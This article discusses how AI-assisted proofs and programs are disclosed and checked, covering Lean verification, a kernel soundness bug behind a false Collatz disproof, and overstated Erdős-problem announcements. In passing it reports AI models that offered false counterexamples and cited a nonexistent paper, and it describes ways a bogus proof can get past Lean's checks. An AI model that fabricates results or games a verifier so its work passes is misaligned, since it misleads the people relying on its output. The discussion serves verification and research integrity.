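# Reporting standards for AI-assisted work: publishing prompts, histories and repositories

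## Why the finished product does not show how it was made

Reporting standards for AI-assisted work are the rules and customs about what people disclose when they announce that an AI system produced something, such as a proof, a program or a scientific finding. Suppose a small company posts a program that turns photographs of paper receipts into a spreadsheet, with the note "Our AI wrote this alone." Anyone can download the program, photograph a few receipts and see that it works.

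The company has claimed more than that. Its claim about the artefact is that the program exists and does its job. Its claim about authorship is that the AI made the program with a certain amount of human help (here, none). Most readers will also infer a claim about generality, that the AI could do as much for other tasks. Anyone who cites the receipts program as evidence of what the AI can do is making a capability claim, which holds only if all three of these claims are true.

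Running the program largely settles the claim about the artefact, but it provides little evidence about authorship. The same files could have come from one request on the first try, or from an engineer who rewrote the difficult half by hand. They could also be the only success in two hundred runs, or a near copy of an open-source project.

Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, imagine two papers that are identical in every word, one written by a person who used no AI and the other generated entirely by AI. Any difference people feel between them must lie outside the text. The idea came from a real case in September 2026, when a journal asked one of the two mathematicians for a brief opinion on a paper by a prominent author. As he read, he began to suspect that AI had generated all of it. A line at the bottom acknowledged AI help, but too vaguely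 for him to tell how much.

*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested whether human and AI-written code can be told apart, using 18 programming problems, each with a human solution and one from each of seven code generators. Two dedicated detectors labelled almost every sample as AI-written, so they scored 50% accuracy on an evenly split set and zero for recognising human code. GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model, did far better when asked only who had written the code. Its F1 score for spotting human code, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, was between 0.75 and 0.95 depending on the generator. When the instructions had it consider vocabulary and apparent purpose first, the score fell to between 0.25 and 0.40. The test is small and the generators are old, so the exact figures probably won't carry over to current systems. Even a perfect detector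 of this kind would only separate human code from machine code, so it could not settle the company's claim, which depends on the word "alone".

A reader who downloads the finished product is even less able to determine how general the AI's capability is. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, writes the capability claim for mathematics as a template with blanks: some AI tools, at some expense and with some level of supervision, can do some tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. The receipts program fills in the task and perhaps the quality, but not the expense, supervision or success rate.

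The success rate alone can change how a reader judges the finished program. Suppose the company's system produces a working program once in twenty tries, and that the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in fifty tries is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The company would very likely have a working program to post, while a customer who ran the same system once would have a 5% chance of getting one.

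First Proof, which tests AI on research problems whose solutions have never been online, provides better evidence about generality. For its second batch, the organisers fixed ten problems in advance, ran four systems under controlled conditions and had experts referee the answers. Tao reports that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, and that computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Although this result pools four systems, it gives readers some basis for guessing how AI would do on another problem.

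### One weekend, and the words for it

The receipts program might have begun on a Friday evening, when an engineer wrote two paragraphs describing what it should do and attached forty sample photographs. The *prompt* is the text given to a model, including any standing instructions, and the files supplied with it.

The model worked through a *harness* rather than a chat window. A harness is the software that feeds a model prompts and tools and decides when it continues or stops. This one ran the model's code, returned the error messages and kept the model going until the tests passed. The phrase "our AI" does not distinguish the model from the harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, notes that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating both together. A rival using the same model with a worse harness might therefore have made no progress.

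The harness also saved a full log of the session, called a *transcript*, with the prompt, the model's replies, and every command it ran and its output. Overnight, the model wrote four pages working out why the program kept confusing the tax with the total. Text that a model writes on its way to an answer is called a *reasoning trace*. In *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, Boldt (2026) compares reasoning traces to scratch paper. Companies often release only a summary of them.

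The code went into a *repository*, which holds a project's files and a dated list of the changes, called *commits*, that produced them. One commit, from 16:40 on Saturday, changed how the program reads dates.

The AI changed the code because the engineer, checking in at half past four, noticed that the program was reading 3 April as 4 March and typed a one-line correction. That was an *intervention*, a human act during the work that changed its course. Choosing between several finished versions would also be one, though people seem less inclined to count it. The commit shows the new code and the time, but only the transcript shows that a person asked for the change.

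The engineer had also started the job six times to get one good run. Six is the *denominator*, the number of runs or problems attempted, against which successes are counted.

An artefact's *record* is everything kept about how it was made, including prompts, transcripts, costs and human decisions. A customer who downloads the receipts program gets none of this, and so lacks the evidence needed to argue about whether a single line of correction and five abandoned runs are compatible with "alone".

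A record can't replace the artefact either. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that ends its transcript by saying the flight is booked. The booking succeeded only if the reservation is in the database.

### Methods sections, proofs and programs

Experimental scientists have long had to report results that readers cannot inspect for themselves. Robert Boyle's readers in the seventeenth century had only an account of an air pump and what happened inside it. A methods section is written for such readers, and describes the materials, instruments, procedure, number of trials and exclusions in enough detail for a stranger to repeat the work. In *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors defends the usual order of introduction, methods, results and discussion as "a reflection of the process of scientific discovery".

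Mathematics and software had less need for records of how work was made. A trained reader can check a proof without knowing whether it took an afternoon or ten years, and a user can test a program by running it. The *Annals of Mathematics* rule for computer-assisted proofs, discussed in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), requires that people referee the human part in the traditional way and that an interested person be able to check that the code does what its authors claim. Nobody has to establish who wrote the pages. Programmers do keep detailed histories of their work, but largely to find out when a fault was introduced.

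The arrangement rested on the unstated assumption that people wrote all the proofs, so a sound paper was fair evidence that somebody had understood something. Hadari and Koberda describe AI as undermining that presumption without changing the quality of the mathematics on the page.

The gap between checking a result and knowing how it was made is widest where the checking is best. A *formalization* is a proof written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. If the formal statement matches the intended one, it gives about as much certainty as anyone could want that the result is correct. But *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a checked proof and withhold the model, the prompts and the failed branches. Outsiders can then review the proof, but they can't replay the discovery or say precisely who or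 what contributed each step.

In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) tried to sort recent AI-assisted results in information theory by whether the AI had answered a short prompt, worked through a long exchange with researchers, or run inside a harness that searched automatically. They could not classify eight of the works from the public accounts, and grouped them under limited disclosure. Three of those eight report main results checked in Lean. A reader can therefore be nearly certain that those theorems are true without knowing whether the researchers typed one question or guided the AI for weeks.

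Announcements of AI results don't make up for this by disclosing more than ordinary papers. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compared public AI accounts of 11 long-standing problems with the human literature on the same problems. The AI accounts focused on settling the problem, while the mathematicians' papers documented procedures and limits more fully. Mathematicians therefore had at least a loose habit of reporting process, which the AI accounts did not match.

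*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds a related pattern in 24 systems that carry out research more or less by themselves. Of these, 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with execution traces or the random seeds needed to rerun them. Developers stated where people entered the process for 88% of the systems, and gave the number of attempts and the rule for selecting among them for 67%.

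Boldt wants mathematicians to follow the example of chemists, who describe their set-up as fully as they can, knowing that chance will always play some part. The same prompt may not give the same proof twice, but others can run it several times and compare the results.

### The secret of the cubic

Boldt also worries that prompting could become a secret art known only to insiders, and compares this with the alchemists and with the sixteenth-century mathematicians who hid their solution of the cubic equation. In the cubic case, a mathematician could produce correct solutions without having discovered the method or having one that worked for every cubic.

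Scipione del Ferro, a lecturer in Bologna, found a way to solve cubic equations but did not publish it. Katscher's *How Tartaglia Solved the Cubic Equation* gives two reported dates for the discovery, 1505 and 1515. On his deathbed, del Ferro passed the secret to a pupil, Antonio Maria Fior. Fior learned to solve only one type, which in modern notation is x³ + px = q. Mathematicians of the time did not use negative numbers, so they treated x³ = px + q as a separate problem with its own rule. Fior still began to boast that he could solve cubics, according to MacTutor's biography *Niccolò Tartaglia* (University of St Andrews).

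In 1535 Fior and Tartaglia, a mathematics teacher in Venice, each set the other thirty problems. Fior's were all of the type he knew how to solve. Tartaglia worked out the rule for himself eight days before the deadline, then solved all thirty in about two hours. Fior made little progress on Tartaglia's problems, which were all different.

Anyone could check an answer in this contest. One of Fior's problems was to find a number which, added to its own cube, makes five. If the number is 1.516, the total is 5.000 to three decimal places. The check is conclusive, but it doesn't show who discovered the rule or whether the person using it could solve any other type of equation. Fior could have given any number of correct answers without revealing that his rule came from del Ferro and covered only one type.

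A prompt is harder to recover from a finished program than Tartaglia's rule was from a worked solution. Girolamo Cardano, a physician in Milan, sent a bookseller to ask Tartaglia for the contest problems with their solutions. By his own one-sided account, translated in MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*, Tartaglia refused because a single worked case would give away the rule. He had a point, since an exact solution to a cubic is an expression in nested roots, and a good mathematician could work back from its form to the method. Nobody can work back from a receipts program to the prompt, so a company can publish the program and still keep its prompts private.

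Tartaglia gave Cardano the rule for the cubic in 1539, after Cardano swore never to publish it. Cardano and his assistant Ludovico Ferrari used it to prove all the cases of the cubic, and Ferrari is also credited with solving the quartic, the equation one degree higher. Cardano decided that the oath no longer bound him when he learned that del Ferro had found the rule before Tartaglia, and in 1545 he published everything, acknowledging del Ferro, Tartaglia and Ferrari. Tartaglia was furious, but the rule had led to more mathematics in the six years after it reached Cardano than in all the time its owners had kept it for contests.

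### Who wants the record, and why

Someone deciding whether to pay for the company's AI cares less about proof of past work than about how the AI will do on the next job and how much supervision it will need. One success is a poor guide to that, because a user usually needs the AI to work every time. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its tries, which will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. A buyer would look first at the number of attempts and the list of human interventions.

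Researchers want to repeat AI-assisted work or reuse its techniques. Tao observes that authors help their colleagues absorb a result by describing the insights and false starts along the way, and that current AI tools, especially proprietary ones, reveal little about how they solve problems. No one else will have that history unless the people running the tools supply it.

The finished product can also leave credit unclear. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted on social media a short AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about which polynomial maps can be undone by other polynomial maps. The post did not explain how the AI had found it. Aaron Lou then posted that an internal OpenAI model had independently discovered essentially the same counterexample, and released the prompt, as Boldt records. This real case closely resembles Hadari and Koberda's pair of identical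 papers. Both counterexamples are correct, but checking them cannot show whether one discovery drew on the other. Releasing the prompt was sensible, though a prompt without a dated transcript still leaves readers to take a good deal on trust.

The public has a less personal stake. Most public debate about AI and mathematics concerns what the systems can do, and Tao complains that the evidence on this is badly skewed because people announce successes and not failures. They also often leave out the number of attempts, the human scaffolding, the computing cost and how far the answer was already in the literature. A run of such announcements doesn't show how often AI succeeds, so it is a poor guide to how fast AI is moving. Tian and Narayanan add that society has a legitimate interest in knowing how AI contributed to important results, and whether human experts understood and endorsed them.

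Not everyone accepts that the history should matter. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), an account of AI-guided proofs, states that once someone has proved and responsibly verified a theorem, its primary mathematical value should not depend on whether they used pencil and paper or an AI system. This seems right about the artefact, and Hadari and Koberda largely agree. But it does not affect the other two claims. A theorem can be equally valuable either way and still be weak evidence that a machine could prove the next one.

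Authors might also object that it is unfair to demand records from them that other mathematicians never have to produce. Boldt replies that people who report AI-generated work have done substantially less of the labour and should carry a heavier burden of proof. That will not persuade someone who spent months guiding a model. Perhaps a better reply is that the demand follows from the announcement. An author who says that an AI found a proof unaided is also making a claim about how the proof was found, and the proof itself is no evidence for that claim.

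*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* raises a concern about incentives that is harder to answer. If readers value a theorem less when its author admits to using AI, and cannot easily detect undisclosed use, authors who disclose are at a disadvantage. Written rules such as the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) ask authors to disclose their tools, but a paper may show no sign that its author ignored them.

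## Checking what can be checked without any record

A reader who has only the finished product can still test it, and should do so before arguing about who made it. If a proof is wrong, it hardly matters whether a person or a machine made the error. Readers can test a formal proof very thoroughly, because a computer does most of the checking and anyone with a large enough machine can repeat it.

### Four checks on a formal proof

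A theorem in Lean consists of a statement, which expresses the theorem in code, and a proof of that statement. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step of the proof against the rules of logic. If the kernel is correct, mistakes elsewhere in Lean cannot let a false theorem through. Most proofs also use Mathlib, a shared library that holds nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

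The reader first compiles the code, running it through Lean to see whether it finishes without errors. This can be hard with very large proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the company had asked the blogger to look at. The blogger's own machine ran out of memory, and the blogger declined to vouch for anything until Anthropic lent a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A project can also compile without Lean opening the file that contains the main theorem, so *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for newcomers, tells them to confirm that the build includes that file.

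The next thing to check is what the proof assumes. In Lean, users can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and they can add axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Someone could add the desired theorem as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and a genuine proof should need only Lean's three standard ones.

A Lean proof can mislead even when its list of axioms is clean. Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, built seven tiny Lean files that all compile, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Listing the axioms exposes two of the files, and rechecking the proofs with the kernel exposes another, which the kernel had not checked the first time. Three more pass every automatic check, including one by a separately written kernel. Only a person who reads their statements and definitions will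 notice that these do not mean what they seem to.

That reading is the third check, and the hardest to automate. Xena's post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip does no harm, since no proof of the statement will compile. A slip that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous, because then the proof does compile.

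Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To know what the code proves, a reader would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The post argues that the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. Presumably a mistake in a definition would have made the theorem false.

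In other cases the mismatch is easy to see. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October 2026 release that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper had a Lean file could easily assume it did.

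No program can take over this comparison entirely. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. This rules out a program that translates every text correctly, but a number theorist can still read one formal statement and see that it is the right one.

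Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, explain that a formal proof shows a theorem is true only if the formal statement matches the written one. It shows that the written proof is right only if it also follows the same argument, and Bastounis and colleagues found that the formalization of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not. Eigner and colleagues suggest translating the formal statement literally back into a sentence and comparing it with the original. They also suggest changing one hypothesis at a time and rerunning the check, since a proof that still passes was not using that hypothesis. They give little weight to agreement between AI systems, because two systems can misread a sentence in the same way.

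### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The fourth check is on the checker itself. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the conjecture, produced with AI help. It contained no "sorry" and the kernel accepted it, but it was not a valid proof.

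In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect de Moura (2026) explains that the cause was a missing check in the kernel. Lean users can define new data types and nest one inside another. To handle a nested type, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. If the original type had a parameter that its contents never mentioned, the auxiliary type left that parameter out, and the kernel never checked it. Someone could put a malformed expression there and use it to derive a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture as easily as refuted it.

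Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the malformed expression, but Kumar's code sent its definition straight to the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

Independent checkers exist to catch this kind of failure, and Kumar's proof had also passed one of them, nanoda, a kernel written separately in another programming language. Nanoda did make the check that Lean's kernel left out, but the week-old version used had an unrelated bug that let it accept the malformed expression. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

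Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compares an independent checker to a spare car towed on a trailer, which fails to start when the first car breaks down. He knew of no case in which such a checker had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, however, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught every one. The mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than from a proof that anyone had relied on, but nanoda's results suggest that a second kernel is worth running, provided it is up to date.

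By October, Lean came with four additional kernels, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still let a false proof through. The developers therefore also made con-ron, a version in a different language with a different compiler, so that a false proof would have to get past both.

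Readers still have to run these tools. In September, the security firm Trail of Bits used a bug outside the kernel to make a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem show the blue check marks that signal success in Lean's editor (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes those marks as sufficient for everyday work, but it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends stricter checks for them. According to *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. The stricter checks still seem sensible, since they mostly require computing time.

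### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

Alpöge, who had posted the Jacobian counterexample in July, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, about a month after these tools became available. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and Lean source code, with no paper. The code was about 17 million lines long.

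The next day Lean's users and developers certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts in number theory had vetted, so nobody had to review thousands of lines of new definitions. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Several kernels, including con-leche and con-ron, then checked the exported proof. The export was inert data, so malicious code in the source files could not interfere with these checks.

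Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. It covered five theorems, which together state the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to a wider family of functions. All 175,187 files compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted every file a second time. The theorems used only the three standard axioms, and nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations they depend on. Rubinstein published the scripts and a dated log so that others could repeat the check.

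On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein ran six kernels on it, and it passed them all. Nobody needed to see a prompt or a transcript to establish that the theorem is proved.

### Proving it again

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, hold that people come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticising it and absorbing it into their own work, and that mechanical checking cannot replace this. Their account of how people become certain fits the Riemann case poorly, because people were certain before anyone had digested the proof. The check did depend on human judgement, but most of that judgement had gone into Mathlib's statement and the kernels before the proof appeared.

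People still lacked an explanation. Rubinstein is writing one with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November draft is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it proves outright.

Mathematicians can also test a result by working through the argument and proving it again themselves. Experts did something close to this after an AI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026. The conjecture limits how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Boldt recounts that the experts explained the disproof in an accompanying article, and that a machine-checked formalization in Lean followed a month later.

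People who write a re-proof have to understand the argument, whereas someone can run a kernel check without understanding it. A re-proof also does not depend on Lean's kernel or on a faithful translation into code. But it takes experts and time, and researchers who start from a published argument may repeat one of its mistakes. Like a kernel check, a re-proof does not show how the first proof was produced.

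### Does a correct proof need a history?

The Riemann hypothesis is probably the best case for the view that a correct proof needs no history. Strangers established one of the most famous results in mathematics within a day, using only the files. Publishing Alpöge's prompts, or even an embarrassing transcript, would not have changed how certain the theorem is.

This argument is right for the claim about the artefact. The strict checks are meant to work even if the author is trying to cheat, so their result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof and cannot show who did.

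The files contain one clue about authorship, their size. Hales puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a result about stacking spheres, at about 500,000 lines and 20 years of human labour. At that rate, 17 million lines would take 680 years, so a machine must have written nearly all of the code. But Anthropic's AI also produced the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem, in 11 days, decades after mathematicians had proved it. A large formalization can therefore be an AI's translation of human ideas, so the line count cannot show where the ideas for the Riemann proof came from.

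People who examined the same files described their authorship differently. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote of "Alpöge's proof" and congratulated him without mentioning Claude. Rubinstein called it the Alpöge/Claude proof, and Breitner called it AI-written. The checks cannot show which description is best, because they cannot show how much Alpöge guided Claude, or whether he supplied the main idea or only encouragement.

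The argument is just as weak for claims of generality. A kernel accepts a valid proof whether it was found at the first attempt or after ten thousand failures. Asking the next model to prove the Riemann hypothesis is no longer a useful test either, since the proof is public and the model may have learned it. Boldt asks people who publish AI-generated mathematics for a formalization as well as the prompts and harness, which makes sense because neither can replace the other.

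### Programs and their tests

Testing a finished program establishes less than checking a finished proof, because the tests cover only the inputs someone tried, whereas a proof about all whole numbers covers every one of them. If the receipts program misread 7% of all receipts, it would still have about a 5% chance of reading forty randomly chosen ones correctly. Eigner and colleagues cite a standard benchmark of AI-written code on which a substantial share of supposedly correct solutions failed under more thorough tests.

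Some programs come with a proof. Con-leche does, so its users can rely on the proof without caring that Claude wrote the code. But its developers could say precisely what the program must never do. It would be much harder to define a correct reading of every crumpled or badly lit receipt, so the company and its customers have to rely on tests.

The history can matter even when checking whether a program like this works. The engineer attached forty sample photographs to the prompt. If the company's tests use the same forty, the model could have written code that handles those receipts and few others, and a perfect score would be weak evidence that the program works on others. A customer can check by photographing new receipts, but a reader who has only the company's test results would need to see the prompt.

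## Stating what the AI did and what people did

Readers cannot tell who made a finished proof or program by checking it, so they depend on how the announcement describes the work. A small change of wording can make a true description false, as happened with some posts about GPT-5 in October 2025.

### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind thousands of questions, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects on a website that marks each one as open or solved. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted about GPT-5's work on ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

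Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, reported that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. Bloom's site listed them as "open", which meant only that he did not know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil's post was removed, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that most of the original posts were gone and that the researchers had admitted their mistake.

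Sellke's phrase meant that a list classified the problems as open, whereas Weil's meant that nobody had solved them. The words "found solutions" probably made the two claims easy to confuse, because they can describe either a literature search or a new proof. Weil could truthfully have written that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Bloom thought the model's literature searching was already impressive.

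### What "solved" leaves open

An announcement that an AI solved a problem can leave open whether somebody else had solved it first. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, addressed this when he posted a proof for Erdős problem 333 on Christmas Day 2025. He wrote that, to the best of his and his friend Liam Price's knowledge, this was the first time a language model had fully autonomously resolved an Erdős problem that no human had resolved. Within a few hours, another user found Erdős's own solution in a 1977 paper, and Barreto accepted the correction, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). His claim was wrong, but it was precise enough for the other user to refute it with a single reference.

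A second question is whether the AI solved the intended problem. In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematical research, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that Aletheia's own checker kept 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant. In the other 50, Aletheia solved an unintended reading of the problem, often a trivial one.

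The team then sorted the 13:

- For two problems, Aletheia had found the first known solution.
- For three, it had found the first solution to one part.
- For three, it had found a solution that turned out to exist already.
- For five, it had located a solution in the literature.

The number of apparently new results fell from nine to five as the team and outside experts found earlier work. A later version of the count also moved problem 935 from the partial solutions to the rediscoveries, leaving four. A company could have announced 63, 13, four or two solved problems from the same week of computing.

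Feng and colleagues say that searching the literature and working out what each problem meant took them longer than any other step. Formal verification would not have helped with either task. For example, a Lean proof of Problem 397 would have been valid, but it would not have revealed that the problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese contest for choosing an Olympiad team.

Within a year of Weil's post, AI had solved more than ten Erdős problems that no one had solved before. By 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. In May a second DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each. OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture came the same month, and in August the company announced that its Astra model had solved three more Erdős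 problems. By 3 August Bloom's database held 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine.

### "Autonomous" and "no human input"

The word "autonomous" doesn't specify which part of the work the AI did alone. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe one paper's results as generated "without any human intervention". But a person had chosen the question, asked the AI for three families of mathematical objects in turn, and written the paper. The description is defensible if it refers only to the mathematics between question and answer, which is what the team means by its top level of autonomy. Someone reading a headline might easily think it covers the rest of the work too.

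Other scales define their highest level differently. At the highest level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, an AI runs one experiment after another without waiting for a person. The researcher still reads its reports from time to time and changes its priorities, which this report counts as interventions. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an AI model for mathematics and search, reserves "full autonomy" for an AI that also chooses its research objectives. On that scale, an AI that answers three questions from a mathematician is one level below the top.

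*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. This seems a better starting point for a disclosure than the AI's degree of independence, because people can usually report their own actions more reliably.

The level can also vary within a project. *ZGCM-1* puts AI at level 4 of 5 for running experiments and deploying the model, but at level 2 for designing its architecture and learning algorithm. Calling the whole project "highly autonomous" would have led readers to credit the AI with design decisions that people made.

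The meaning of "no human input" depends on what counts as input. Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem when told that nobody knew the answer, so they wrote prompts that made the problem seem easier than it was. Price also gave each answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until he had something that looked workable. Both techniques affect whether the AI produces a proof, though neither supplies a mathematical idea. "No human input" could mean that nobody gave a mathematical hint, that nobody typed anything after the first prompt, or that nobody looked at the work until the AI had finished. An author can say which of these they mean. Conflicting accounts of the human input to the Navier–Stokes work involve the same ambiguity. Similarly, Cursor said its AI agents built a web browser "from scratch", which does not specify what existing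 code the agents drew on.

### One theorem under several schemes

Several groups have proposed standard ways to divide the credit. A small theorem from December 2025 is a good test of them because its author recorded in unusual detail how it came about.

In *Extremal Descendant Integrals on Moduli Spaces of Curves*, Schmitt (2025) studies numbers that depend on how a fixed total is split among several exponents. The paper proves that the number is largest when the split is as even as possible and smallest when one exponent gets the whole total. In the simplest case, with six exponents that add up to 3, the number is 3! divided by the product of the exponents' factorials, so the split 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 gives 6 and the split 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 gives 1. The proof for the largest value shows that moving one unit from one exponent to another that is at least two smaller never lowers the number. Repeating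 this move eventually makes the split as even as possible.

Schmitt, a mathematician at ETH Zürich, wanted a toy problem to try out a program that uses AI to search for good solutions. While helping to set it up, Claude noticed in the first computations that even splits seemed to give larger values, and the search soon confirmed this. Schmitt formulated the conjecture, asked colleagues whether it was open, and submitted it to IMProofBench, a benchmark of research-level proofs. Several models handled only the simplest case or offered only vague suggestions. Some claimed false counterexamples, and at least one cited a paper that does not exist. Multiple runs of three OpenAI models, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, arrived at the same proof.

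Tian and Narayanan grade each stage of AI-assisted work separately. Formulation runs from F-0, where people supply the problem, to F-2, where the AI originates it. The solution is graded S-0 if it came from a direct prompt, S-1 if it came from a long exchange, and S-2 if it came from work inside a harness. Checks of the reasoning run from A-0 (incomplete) to A-3 (formal), and checks of calculations have a separate N scale. Exposition runs from T-0, led by the AI, to T-2, led by people.

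Schmitt proposes three practices in an appendix and follows them in the paper. The practices are to include a methods section with sample prompts, visually mark paragraphs with substantial AI text, and prominently explain the result's importance to non-experts.

GAIDeT, the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy, is meant for journals in every field. In the interview *Taxonomy of Delegation*, Pinter and Suchikova (2025) explain that authors tick the tasks they delegated, such as translation or code generation, and a website produces a declaration. Suchikova, one of the taxonomy's creators, opposes requiring authors to submit prompts because a project may involve hundreds of them, prompts can contain confidential data, and rerunning them may not reproduce the output.

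The Aletheia paper gives each result a letter and a number. H means people did the core mathematics, C means people and AI both made essential contributions, and A means AI did essentially all of the core mathematics. The number rates mathematical significance from 0 (an exercise) to 4 (a landmark). The paper also introduces the *human-AI interaction card*, a short table of who asked what and what the response was, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs.

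The table applies each scheme to the proof for the largest value.

| Scheme | Entry for this proof | What a reader would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and Narayanan's stages | F-1, S-2, A-1, N-0, T-0 | Which models failed |
| Schmitt's practices | Proof marked as AI text, methods appendix, note on its modest importance | How many runs there were |
| GAIDeT | A list of tasks and tools | Whose idea the proof was |
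| Aletheia levels | A1 or A2 | That an AI also noticed the pattern |
| Interaction card | Schmitt asks for a proof, GPT-5 supplies it, Schmitt corrects a remark | Which models failed, unless he adds a row |

Some of these entries are debatable. F-1 is the grade for a problem that an AI refined, and it fits because Schmitt chose the topic and Claude pointed to the answer. Someone who counted only the work done after Schmitt submitted the conjecture would write F-0. Tian and Narayanan gave F-0 to all 24 results in their own table.

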